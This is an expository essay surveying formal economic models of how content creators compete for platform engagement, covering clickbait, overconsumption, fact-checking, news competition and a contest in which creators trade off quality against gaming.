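# Clickbait and User Welfare When Creators Compete for Engagement

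## Creators, engagement and clickbait: the terms of the question

Social media feeds, video sites and news apps hold far more material than anyone could look at, so the companies that run them use software to pick what each user sees. The software usually ranks items by engagement, meaning measured user responses such as clicks, watch time, shares or comments. Creators know this, and they can raise engagement by making better content or by using tricks, most famously clickbait headlines, that draw a response but leave the user worse off. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how creators compete for engagement to work out when this competition produces good content, when it produces clickbait, and what a platform could do about it.

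The models have three parties. The platform typically wants engagement, because advertising revenue tends to follow it. Creators want exposure, and most models give a creator a fixed reward, set at 1 for convenience, each time the platform shows her work to a user. She bears the production cost whether or not anyone sees the work. Users accept content only if it is worth more to them than whatever else they could be doing. Creators publish first, the platform then chooses what to show, and the user accepts or declines.

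Creators can put two kinds of effort into an item. Quality, written q, raises both engagement and the user's benefit. Gaming, written g, raises engagement but lowers the user's benefit. An item can have a lot of both, like a careful investigation under a lurid headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) point out in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that enough gaming can make even a high-quality item worse for the user than nothing.

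### What counts as clickbait

Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will find. Such posts drew a lot of clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. Yet when Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. This is a stated preference, and some of the users who expressed it presumably clicked on such posts too.

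*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) offers an explanation for the mismatch. It interprets curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in what they know. The feeling is intense and short-lived, it is associated with impulsive behaviour, and satisfying it tends to disappoint. A headline can create such a gap in a few words, and clicking is the quickest way to close it, even when the reader would not otherwise have thought the answer worth looking up.

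Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, define clickbait entirely by this curiosity gap, as a headline or teaser that deliberately leaves out part of the information to arouse curiosity and get the click. Because a headline writer's intent can't be observed, their practical test is whether something is missing that the context does not supply. A headline reporting that the golfer María Fassi had caught COVID-19 is ordinary news. A headline reporting that "a Real Madrid player" had caught it before a match against Inter is clickbait, because by then matches went ahead despite such cases and the only news was which player would miss the match.

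This definition separates clickbait from several things that people often lump in with it:

- **Exaggeration** inflates the story. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, reported that Facebook could detect bad headlines better by looking for withholding and exaggeration separately. Their example of withholding is "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…", and their example of exaggeration has ginger tea as the secret of everlasting youth.
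- **Sensational content** can be fully disclosed. A headline about a crocodile eating two sharks on an Australian beach tells the reader exactly what the video contains, so Mordecki and colleagues do not count it.
- **Falsehood** is a separate matter again, since a teasing headline may be accurate and the article may answer it. One headline in their collection invites readers to find out the day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar, and the article gives the price.
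- **Rage bait** works through outrage instead of curiosity, a distinction that Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026), in *Click It or Leave It*, take from recent research on journalism.

The narrow definition seems easier to apply consistently. Three annotators labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news outlets and reached a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.825, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 in earlier projects. Two of the three had written the criteria themselves, though, which probably raised their score.

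In the models, gaming is a much wider category than clickbait. It also includes rage bait and videos built to keep people watching after they have stopped enjoying themselves. Some clickbait, such as the headline about the dollar, counts as gaming only to a small degree, because it wastes only a click and a few seconds of the reader's time.

### When creators respond to the ranking

It is tempting to judge a ranking rule by taking the content that exists and asking whether the rule finds each user the best of it. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give a small example of what this leaves out. Two providers compete for three users. Provider 1 can publish either item A or item B, while provider 2 has only item C. Each user's satisfaction with each item lies between 0 and 1:

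| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (provider 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B (provider 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C (provider 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the platform shows every user the item they like best. If provider 1 publishes B, users 1 and 2 see C, user 3 sees B, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If it publishes A, user 1 still sees C, but users 2 and 3 see A. User 2 likes A slightly more than C, and user 3 barely likes A but likes C even less. Provider 1 therefore publishes A to reach two users instead of one, and total satisfaction drops to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0.

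A cruder rule shows each item with a probability proportional to the user's satisfaction with it. For any given pair of items this rule is worse, since it sometimes shows people their second choice. With the same numbers as before, it yields 1.84 instead of 2.0 when A and C are on offer, and 2.43 instead of 2.6 when B and C are. But provider 1 now expects 1.84 displays from B and only 1.30 from A, so it publishes B. Users end up with 2.43, which is more than the 2.0 they get under the original rule, where provider 1 publishes A.

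In this example, the platform measures satisfaction and ranks by it, and nobody games the system. Users still lose because provider 1 cares about the number of displays and gains nothing from how much users like what they see. Clickbait adds a second problem, a gap between what the platform measures and what users get.

### Equilibrium and the one-prize contest

Researchers predict what creators will do by finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no creator gains by deviating alone. Provider 1 publishing A under the best-match rule is a "pure" equilibrium because it involves no randomising. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that if a rule always shows the user something and meets four modest fairness conditions (for instance, it never shows a worthless item, and it treats equally liked items equally), then for some users and items the providers have no pure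 equilibrium.

In the simplest contest between creators, two of them compete for one slot in front of one user. The slot is worth 1, the platform gives it to whichever creator puts in more effort, and each creator pays for her own effort whether or not she wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

If both creators put in 0.4, each wins half the time and nets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. Either could put in 0.41 instead, win for certain and net 0.59, so 0.4 each is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any equal effort below 1. At 1 each, both lose 0.5 on average and would do better putting in nothing. Unequal efforts are not an equilibrium either, because the loser would do better putting in nothing. If she already puts in nothing, the winner would gain by cutting back to a tiny effort, which the loser would then gain by beating.

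What remains is to be unpredictable. Let F(x) be the probability that the rival puts in less than x. A creator who puts in x then expects F(x) − x. She will only be willing to randomise over a range of efforts if they all pay the same, and an effort of zero pays zero, because it never wins. So F(x) − x = 0 throughout, which gives

F(x) = x for x between 0 and 1.

Each creator chooses her effort at random, with every level from 0 to 1 equally likely. An effort of 0.3 wins 30% of the time and costs 0.3, and an effort of 0.9 wins 90% of the time and costs 0.9, so both give an expected profit of zero, and no other effort does better. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proves that this is the only equilibrium with two equal contestants. Their efforts add up on average to 1, the full value of the prize.

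If two creators put all their effort into quality, the user sees the better of two random draws, which averages 2/3. More competitors do not help her. With three equal creators there are many equilibria, but all three behave alike in only one, where each puts in less than x with probability √x. The best of the three then averages only 0.6, because each creator is more likely to lose and so puts in little effort more often.

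This description is useful even if real creators don't deliberately randomize, as long as rivals cannot foresee how much work each of them will do. The model then predicts that content will range from careless to excellent, even among creators with identical abilities and costs.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Arguments about engagement ranking often go wrong because people have different outcomes in mind. Quality consumed is the average quality, q, of the content users consume, ignoring any gaming in that content. Engagement is the response to that content that the platform records. User welfare is the average benefit users get from what they consume. Total surplus is user welfare plus creators' profits, excluding the platform's revenue.

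Suppose an article with quality q and gaming g gets engagement of q + g and gives its reader a benefit of q − g. A plain article with quality 0.5 and no gaming has engagement and benefit of 0.5 each. A baited article with quality 0.6 and gaming 0.5 has engagement of 1.1 and a benefit of 0.1. A platform that moves readers from the plain article to the baited one can truthfully report higher engagement and higher quality consumed, even though its readers lose four-fifths of their benefit.

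Total surplus and user welfare can move in opposite directions even without gaming. If the user's benefit equals quality in the two-creator contest, then on average she gets 2/3 and the creators get nothing, so total surplus is 2/3. If both creators did no work and split the slot evenly, the user would get nothing and the creators would get 1 between them. Competition therefore helps the user but lowers total surplus, because a third of all the effort goes into work she never sees.

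The literature does not use "social welfare" consistently. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use "social welfare of the players" for the expected number of displays, which does not measure how users fare. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, use "social welfare" for the total utility of users, which in their model equals the total utility of creators.

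### How the models developed

This line of research begins with a 2011 model by Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee of sites that rely on user contributions, such as review pages and question-and-answer forums. The model assumes that contributors want attention. Ghosh explains in a 2012 survey, *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, that contributors in this model choose whether to take part and how good to make their contribution. If exposure does not depend on quality, they flood the site with poor material. A simple rule for eliminating contributions fixes this, and as the audience grows, quality approaches the best attainable while the number of contributors keeps rising. Ghosh and Hummel (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, reached a similarly favourable result for the common practice of ranking contributions by their ratings.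 As attention grows without limit, even the lowest quality in any equilibrium becomes optimal.

These results depend on what contributors can do in the models. Quality has a single dimension, as Ghosh acknowledged, and ratings depend on quality and chance. Contributors can improve their expected ratings only by raising quality, so clickbait cannot arise.

A second strand came from research on search engines, where publishers adjust their pages to rank higher. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz extended it to recommendation, and *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (2018) credits them with the first study of how to design a recommendation rule for strategic content providers. Their providers choose among items, as in the example of A, B and C, and any loss to users comes from the providers' choice of item. Yao and colleagues give an everyday example in which most users are sports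 fans and a few like travel, so every creator may end up posting about sports.

Much of the mathematics comes from work on contests. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) ties proportional rewards for creators to the contest that Gordon Tullock analysed in 1967, where a contestant's chance of winning is her share of the total effort. Baye and colleagues noted that Tullock's contest turns into the all-pay auction as efforts are raised to higher and higher powers before the shares are calculated. Proportional sharing and winner-takes-all therefore belong to the same family of contests.

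Yao and colleagues proved that when creators earn in proportion to user satisfaction, competition among them never makes users lose more than half of the best achievable welfare, and the loss is smaller when users choose, somewhat unpredictably, from a longer list. The proof assumes that engagement and satisfaction are the same thing. Other researchers went to the opposite extreme, holding quality fixed and letting creators only game. Immorlica and colleagues combined the two in a model where each creator decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into the same piece of content. Strategic classification, the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm, also distinguishes useful effort from manipulation, but the people it studies face only a decision rule, whereas creators also compete with each other.

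## Why engagement can rise while users get worse off

Ranking by engagement assumes that what people choose shows what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. If this always held, a longer session would mean a happier user, and a click would mean the reader wanted the article. The assumption can fail through overconsumption, when a user knows what the content is worth to her but keeps going after she would like to stop. It can also fail through deception, when she can't judge an item until she opens it, and by then her click has counted.

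### Overconsumption and the two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host serving potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or she may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else, so refilling it could make her worse off. The platform in their model wants to make the user as well off as possible but observes only how long she stays, so any harm comes from misreading her rather than from greed.

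The user scrolls through a stream of items and has two selves. Her reflective self gets an average benefit of v from each item while she still wants content, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing, for each item. After each item there is a probability s that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she still gives up W for each. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability m the item hooks her, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call m the moreishness of the content and s its span. (They write p and q for these probabilities, but q stands for quality here.) The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, with accurate expectations of how the visit will go.

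A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part contains the first item, a second with probability s, a third with probability s², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − s) items. It makes no difference during this part whether an item hooks her, because she would have gone on anyway. The unwanted part begins only if the last item she wanted happens to hook her. It contains a first item with probability m, a second with probability m², and so on, which adds up to m/(1 − m). The expected length of a session is

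1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m).

Each wanted item is worth v − W to her on balance, and each unwanted item costs her W. Her expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − s) − W·m/(1 − m).

The paper uses the same expressions with different letters. It adds the condition that if the net benefit is negative, the user stays away, and both session length and benefit are zero.

Suppose an item is worth v = 2 to a user, her time is worth W = 1, and s = 0.8, so she wants five items on average.

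| Moreishness m | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The content is equally valuable to her in every row and differs only in how strongly it keeps her consuming. At m = 0.9, a visit would last 14 items, but she doesn't visit because she knows it would leave her worse off.

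The user breaks even when the unwanted items cancel out the gain of 5 from the wanted ones, which happens when m/(1 − m) = 5, or m = 5/6. Sessions then last 10 items and give the user no net benefit. A platform that raised m in small steps would see session length climb from 5 to 10 and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever v is greater than W and the platform can vary only m, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero benefit. Real users differ in how much they value the content, so they would presumably quit at different points, and the platform's total would decline before it collapsed.

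In this model, only the platform is mistaken. The user knows what a typical visit is like, so she would learn nothing new from a reputation for wasting people's time. She can stay away, but this only keeps her benefit from going below zero. The model leaves out the case where she underestimates m and could keep visiting at a loss until she learns better.

### When engagement is a sound guide

If m is zero and the value of an item is fixed, longer sessions can only come from a higher s, so engagement is a good measure of benefit. It is also a good measure, up to a point, when the content that hooks people more also pleases them more. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. With v = 2 + m, and W and s as before, the user's benefit rises from 5 at m = 0 to about 6.5 at m = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero at about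 m = 0.9, where sessions average 14.5 items. Session length rises smoothly throughout, although only the first extra item or so is good for her.

They then prove a general result about any collection of content that a platform might choose from. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, then it has either higher moreishness, or a longer span and a lower value per item. Longer span and lower value together can leave a user worse off even if she has no impulsive self. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If a short series has value v = 3 per video and span s = 0.5, a user watches 2 videos and gains 4. If a padded series has v = 1.5 and s = 0.8, she watches 5 videos and gains 2.5, so the padded series gets more engagement even though she benefits less.

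Engagement is a good guide to user welfare when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Suppose moreishness never exceeds a, and every item's value lies within b of some common value v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the best content for the user gives sessions of length T, choosing by engagement lowers her benefit by at most 2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of 5 items, that is about 0.6, out of a benefit of about 5. But the platform does not observe a or b, so it cannot tell from session lengths alone whether a change that lengthened sessions made the content better or harder to stop consuming.

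A platform could use a small amount of survey data, asking people after a session how worthwhile it was and comparing long sessions with short ones. If s and m are equal, about half of any session is wanted on average, so an extra item adds v/2 and subtracts W, and satisfaction rises with length only if v is more than 2W. If m is greater than s, satisfaction must eventually fall with length, because very long sessions consist mostly of unwanted items, and if s is greater, it must eventually rise. Satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests content that is both valuable and moreish. The comparison assumes that long and short sessions come from similar users watching similar content, but on a real platform the people with the longest sessions may be the ones who like it most.

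The formulas also show why a platform might put breaks in a feed. When a platform mixes several kinds of content at random, the mixture behaves like a single kind whose m, s and v are the weighted averages of theirs. A break reminder is an item with little value and little moreishness. In the feed with m = 0.9 that drove the user away, replacing one item in five with a break that has v = 0, m = 0 and the same span lowers the averages to v = 1.6 and m = 0.72. A visit then lasts about 7.6 items, and the user's benefit rises from −4 to 0.4, so she comes back even though a fifth of what she sees has no value to her. Replacing one item in ten would not be enough, because her benefit would still be slightly negative.

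Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that picks from existing content, and they leave creators out. Immorlica and colleagues borrow their formulas for a contest in which creators choose how much of each kind of effort to make.

### Deception before the click

Readers usually have only the headline to help them decide whether to click on a news story. *The Model of Clickbait* (Odora, 2025) examines whether an outlet's concern for its reputation, with or without a fact-checker, keeps it honest when it interacts with the same reader twice.

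Suppose a reader wants to know whether a common food additive is harmful, and the initial probability that it is harmful is 1/2. Avoiding it is a nuisance, so she will do so only if the probability of harm is at least h. Odora places h between 1/2 and 5/8, and this example uses 0.6. The outlet investigates with effort e, which costs it e², and its evidence is correct with probability 1/2 + e, so with no effort the evidence is no better than a coin toss. The outlet can write any headline it likes, but the article must report the evidence accurately. The reader sees the article only if she clicks, which is a tiny inconvenience, and she never sees how much effort went into it.

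An outlet is either good, meaning it wants the reader to make the right decision, or opportunistic, meaning it wants only the click. Its reputation, R, is the probability the reader assigns to the outlet being good.

In the final period an opportunistic outlet makes no effort, because the reader decides whether to click before she can see anything that effort would change. A good outlet's effort helps her only when the evidence points to harm, which happens half the time, so the outlet chooses effort e to maximise e/2 − e², which gives e = 1/4. When the reader finds evidence of harm in an article, she puts the probability of harm at 1/2 + R/4, which is above 0.6 only if R is above 0.4. If R is lower, she ignores the outlet, and even a good outlet has no reason to investigate.

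When R is above 0.4, what Odora calls the clickbait equilibrium is possible. The good outlet writes honest headlines. The reader would not avoid the additive without a warning, so she never clicks on a reassuring headline, and the opportunistic outlet therefore always announces harm. She clicks on every alarming headline, even though she knows some are bait, because the article might give her a reason to avoid the additive. If R is 0.5, one in three alarming headlines leads to an article that does not support it.

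The reader fails to recognize some of the bait even after reading the article. The careless outlet's evidence is no better than a coin toss, so half the time it points to harm. The article then matches the headline, but neither is informative. The opportunistic outlet needs a reputation that is good but not perfect. If the reader were certain that the outlet was good, she would learn everything from the headline and would not need to click.

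Without fact-checking, an opportunistic outlet makes no effort in the first period, even though it still has a reputation to protect. Its evidence points to harm half the time however hard it works, so nothing that readers see depends on its effort. Readers learn that the outlet is opportunistic if an article contradicts its headline, but the outlet's reputation doesn't change if the two agree.

### Why better fact-checking can hurt the reader

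Now suppose that, at the end of the first period, a fact-checker establishes the truth with probability β. Good outlets are right more often, so an outlet's reputation R rises when a story is confirmed and falls when it is refuted. If a refutation would take R below 0.4, the outlet risks losing its clicks in the second period. This risk leads even the opportunistic outlet to exert effort of roughly β/4. The good outlet was already working for the reader's sake, and its effort stays close to 0.25.

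More reliable checks therefore make the two types of outlet more alike. Suppose R starts at 0.5. If checks succeed 40% of the time, the opportunistic outlet's effort is 0.10, compared with the good outlet's 0.25, and a refuted story reduces R to 0.38. The reader then stops clicking, which gives the opportunistic outlet a reason to make the effort. If checks succeed 60% of the time, the opportunistic outlet's effort would be 0.15, and a refuted story would reduce R only to 0.41. The reader would keep clicking, so the outlet would have no reason to make the effort. But if it made none, a refuted story would reduce R to 0.33, the reader would stop clicking, and the outlet would have a reason to make an effort. At this success rate, no level of effort by the opportunistic outlet is consistent with the beliefs it produces in the reader. In the only equilibrium left in the class that Odora studies,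 neither type investigates and the reader clicks on nothing in the first period.

With these numbers, the switch happens when fact-checks succeed about 51% of the time. Over the two periods, the reader gains about 0.04 with no fact-checking, about 0.06 when checks succeed 40% of the time, and only about 0.01 when they succeed more than 51% of the time. A perfectly informed reader would gain 0.4.

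This happens only to outlets of middling reputation, between 0.4 and 0.57 in the example. Above that range, a refutation never deters the reader, so checking changes nothing. Somewhat below 0.4, moderately reliable checks help. When checks succeed 40% of the time, an outlet with a reputation of 0.37 makes an effort and gets clicks that it would not get otherwise.

The conclusion that better checking can hurt is more fragile than the rest of the model. It depends on the reader's trust having a sharp threshold and on Odora considering only equilibria in which the opportunistic outlet always runs the alarming headline. The drop might be gentler if the outlet ran it only some of the time. The conclusion also depends on the reader learning about the outlet from one check at a time. Over a long record of checks, even a small difference in accuracy between the two types of outlet would eventually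 show.

*Reducing Misinformation* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which fact-checking improved the overall quality of the news available to readers but did not lead firms to make their own articles more accurate. Odora's model allows for this result when reputations are very high or very low, but the experiment does not support the assumption that checks make outlets work harder.

### More outlets and thinner attention

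Readers can end up with worse articles even when nobody deceives them. In *Competition for Attention and News Quality*, Chen and Suen (2023) try to explain why the number of news outlets has grown while the quality of news has declined. In their model, readers decide how much attention to give each outlet, and outlets decide how accurate to make their reporting. When a new outlet enters, the industry as a whole becomes more informative, so readers need each outlet less and shift some of their attention away from the existing ones. Those outlets then gain less from accurate reporting and cut back on it, which leads readers to give them even less attention, and accuracy falls further.

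Reducing the effort it takes to read the news does not solve the problem, because the market then has room for more outlets and the quality of each still falls. Chen and Suen's *Online Appendix to "Competition for Attention and News Quality"* proves that even when readers find it easier to pay attention to outlets that share their bias, each outlet's reports follow the facts less closely as the number of outlets grows.

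Readers in this model correctly judge each outlet's reliability, so a better-informed public would not reverse the decline. It is unclear whether readers as a group end up worse off, because each outlet is worse but they have more outlets to draw on. The loss is clearest for someone who reads only one or two outlets.

In the laboratory experiment in *Reducing Misinformation*, by contrast, firms spent significantly more on accuracy when readers got their news from multiple sources, and competition reduced misinformation more than fact-checking did. Both findings can be right, because a reader who compares several sources can catch an outlet's errors, whereas Chen and Suen study what happens as more outlets divide up a limited amount of attention. Which effect is stronger on a real platform probably depends on how often people compare stories.

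### When readers can pay to be choosy

Chen and Suen's readers evaluate each outlet, but many people on a feed read whatever appears. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) includes both behaviours. Each of N providers publishes one item per period, either good or poor. Good items cost more to make, but both kinds earn the provider the same amount per view. Each consumer has time for only a fraction σ of the items. She can read at random, or she can search at a cost c, reading the good items first and filling any remaining time with poor ones. A good item is worth D more to her than a poor one. Over time, providers and consumers copy whichever strategy yields the higher payoff.

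Whether any good content survives depends first on what searching gains. Let x be the share of items that are good. If good items are scarce, with x less than σ, a searcher reads all Nx of them and a random reader comes across only σNx, so searching gains N·x·(1 − σ)·D. If they are plentiful, a searcher fills all of her σN slots with good items and a random reader still gets σNx, so searching gains N·σ·(1 − x)·D. The gain rises with x until x equals σ and then falls, so it can never be more than

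N·σ·(1 − σ)·D.

If even this is less than c, nobody keeps searching. Good items then get no more views than poor ones, so providers stop making good items.

With 20 providers, σ = 0.5 and D = 1, a consumer can gain at most 5 by searching. If searching costs 10, the market collapses into poor content. If D is 3 and searching costs 2, good content can survive. In Chujyo and colleagues' example with 100 consumers, a payment of 1 per view and an extra cost of 2 for a good item, the market settles with 93% of providers making good items and fewer than 4% of consumers searching. Those few searchers are enough because they give all their views to good items, which covers the extra cost of making them. The other consumers usually get good content without searching. If poor content spreads, more people find it worthwhile to search, which restores the reward for making good items, and the market swings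 by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. When good items pay less well, everyone may search and still only some providers will make them, 60% in another of their examples.

Chujyo and colleagues conclude that lasting quality does not depend on a favourable start, but their analysis qualifies this because the collapsed state is always stable. With the numbers above, searching is not worthwhile if fewer than one provider in fifteen makes good items, so a market that has lost nearly all its good content and its searchers will not recover without help. The researchers also suggest, tentatively, that generative AI could bring collapse closer by adding to the amount of content consumers have to search.

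The random readers are the ones who lose out, because they get poor items for as long as checking takes more effort than it is worth. They need not be mistaken about anything, since not checking can be a sensible choice. Reputation can't help them in the model because providers are anonymous, so consumers can't recognize them from one period to the next.

### Outlets that come and go

Reputation was long the standard answer to deception before the click. A reader can't inspect a story in advance, but real outlets have names, so she can remember which ones misled her. Munger (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, argues that online news has weakened this protection, and uses the economic theory of contestable markets to explain how.

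William Baumol and his co-authors developed the theory of contestable markets in the early 1980s with airlines in mind. In a contestable market, firms can enter and leave freely, newcomers have the same technology as established firms, and nobody has to make an investment they can't get back. A newcomer can then enter quickly, undercut the established firms and leave with its profits when they respond, which Baumol called "hit-and-run" competition. For ordinary goods, this threat benefits customers by keeping prices low even when there are few sellers.

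News is different because reputation is one of the investments a publisher can't recover. A newspaper that spent decades building trust could expect newcomers to struggle for readers, and its profits paid for investigative reporting that rivals could copy for nothing. Munger argues that social media removed the need for that investment. On Facebook each story competes on its own, without a front page or a subscription to tie it to the publisher's other work. A link to an unknown site looks much like a link to the *New York Times*. Likes, shares and friends' recommendations give readers another reason to trust a story. It can therefore gain credibility as it spreads, first among people who are unlikely to check it and then among more careful readers who see that others have shared it. Munger calls this a credibility cascade.

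Some publishers made money without relying on readers to come back because they trusted the site. In 2013 Jestin Coler set up twenty or more sites written by anonymous freelancers. During the 2016 US election campaign, one of them, the *Denver Guardian*, ran an invented story about the death of an FBI agent. Coler reportedly made hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, moved from health sites to sites about American politics and found that pro-Trump stories did best on Facebook.

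In Odora's model, an opportunistic outlet makes an effort only if there is a second period in which it could lose its clicks. A hit-and-run site has no second period, so a fact-check that arrives after the story has spread does it no harm, and its owner can start again under a new name. The new site starts with the reputation readers give any unfamiliar name, plus whatever its shares and likes add. If that is enough to get a click, readers can fall for one site after another, and what they learn about each will be of little use against the next.

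Readers are not all equally exposed. Munger cites tracking data from the 2016 election in which 19% of people aged 60 or over read at least one pro-Trump fake news article, compared with 7% of younger people. The tenth of news consumers whose reading was most conservative made nearly 59% of all visits to fake news sites. Munger acknowledges that many readers still choose outlets by reputation, so the market is only partly contestable. The article offers no new evidence, and its economic model has a mixed record. The theory had led people to expect many low-cost airlines to enter the American market after deregulation, but the large airlines consolidated.

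Munger's description of Facebook also allows for a different outcome, since whoever controls distribution can partly take over the role reputation used to play. Upworthy, founded in March 2012 and known for headlines that withheld information, had more than 80 million visitors a month within two years. Facebook announced in November 2013 that it would penalise deceptive headlines, and a year later Upworthy had 20 million. The timing fits Munger's view that the change in ranking caused the site's decline, though readers may also have been tiring of the style.

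Splitting news into separate stories does not necessarily favour clickbait. *Is Google hurting quality online journalism?* (American Economic Association, 2016) summarises a study of aggregators such as Google News, which show stories from many publishers side by side. The study concluded that aggregators do not give publishers an incentive to produce cheap clickbait and may even draw more attention to rigorous reporting.

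## A contest in which creators choose both quality and clickbait

In Odora's model, outlets decide how hard to investigate and what headline to write, but they have no rivals. Chen and Suen model competing outlets without clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues include both competition and clickbait in one model.

### The rules of the contest

The contest has four stages. First, two or more creators each choose a quality q and an amount of gaming g for one item, without seeing the others' choices. Second, a user arrives. Users can differ in their tolerance t for gaming, and creators know only how common each tolerance is, but the platform knows the arriving user's tolerance. Third, the platform removes every item that would leave her worse off and shows her the most engaging of the rest, breaking ties at random. Finally, she accepts the item if its benefit to her, relative to whatever else she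 could be doing, is zero or more.

With the usual reward of 1, a creator's expected payoff is

(probability that the platform shows the item and the user accepts it) − (cost of the item).

The formula in the paper requires only that an item be shown. On their conference poster, Immorlica and colleagues also require that the user accept the item, and their proofs rely on this condition. The difference matters only when no item is good enough for the user, because under the shorter formula a creator would then be rewarded for an item the user turns down.

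Most of the results use a linear version of the model:

benefit = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

cost = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The baseline utility α is the benefit of an item made with no effort. Each unit of gaming reduces the benefit by 1/t, where t is the user's tolerance, so a user with a tolerance of 2 minds gaming half as much as a user with a tolerance of 1. Because γ is below 1, gaming always takes less effort than quality to get the same engagement. Immorlica and colleagues illustrate this with Twitter, whose ranking counted retweets the same whether or not they added a comment. A few offensive words can provoke many indignant comments, while checking the facts takes hours.

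The same formulas describe the scrolling user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Let q = s/(1 − s), where s is the content's span, and g = m/(1 − m), where m is its moreishness. A session then lasts q + g + 1 items. If an item is worth v = 2 to the user and her time is worth W = 1, her benefit from the session is q − g + 1, which is the linear model with t = 1 and α = 1. The feed with s and m both at 0.8 has q = g = 4, so it again gives a session of 9 items and a benefit of 1. But competing creators now choose s and m, and each choice has a cost.

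### Why creators add only as much quality as they need

Suppose a creator wants a certain amount of engagement. If she replaces one unit of quality with one unit of gaming, engagement stays the same, her cost falls by 1 − γ, and the user's benefit falls by 1 + 1/t. She doesn't care about the user's benefit as long as it does not drop below zero, so she keeps swapping until it reaches zero or she has no quality left to replace.

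For example, let t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. An item with q = 1 and g = 1 has an engagement of 2, gives the user a benefit of 1 and costs the creator 1.1. If the creator replaces half a unit of quality with clickbait, so that q = 0.5 and g = 1.5, engagement is still 2, but the cost falls to 0.65 and the user's benefit falls to zero. At q = 0.4 and g = 1.6, the benefit would be −0.2 and the user would decline the item.

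So an item with gaming g contains just enough quality to keep the user, which is

q = max(0, g/t − α).

The baseline utility pays for the first tα units of gaming. Up to that point the creator needs no quality at all, and after it every further unit of gaming requires 1/t units of quality to make up for it. An item with gaming g therefore costs

C(g) = γg when g is at most tα, and

C(g) = γg + g/t − α when g is more than tα.

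(If α is negative, even an item without gaming needs some quality, and only the second line applies.)

Each creator now has one decision instead of two, because her choice of g determines q. Engagement rises with g along this line, so the platform shows the user the item with the most gaming. The ranking rewards q + g rather than gaming in particular, but among the acceptable items that creators are willing to make, those with the highest q + g are also the most heavily gamed.

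### How competition settles the amount of gaming

The remaining problem is almost the same as the one-prize contest between two creators, with C(g) in place of the cost of effort. Let F(g) be the probability that the rival uses less gaming than g. A creator who chooses g has an expected payoff of F(g) − C(g).

As in that contest, creators must randomise. There can't be a gap in the range of amounts they choose from. Someone just above the gap could drop to the bottom of it and pay less without reducing her chance of winning. The smallest amount in the range never wins, so it must cost nothing, and every amount must pay zero as before, which gives

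F(g) = C(g), up to the point where C(g) reaches 1.

No creator would go beyond that point, because the item would cost more than the slot is worth. With P creators, each must beat all P − 1 rivals, so the equation becomes F(g)^(P−1) = C(g).

Now take two creators, with t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0. The first unit of gaming is free and needs no quality to offset it, so every creator uses it. Beyond that, C(g) = g − 1, so F(g) = g − 1 for g between 1 and 2. Each creator picks her gaming at random from 1 to 2, with every level equally likely, and sets q = g − 1. Some of the items she might make are:

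| Quality q | Gaming g | Engagement | User's benefit | Cost | Chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

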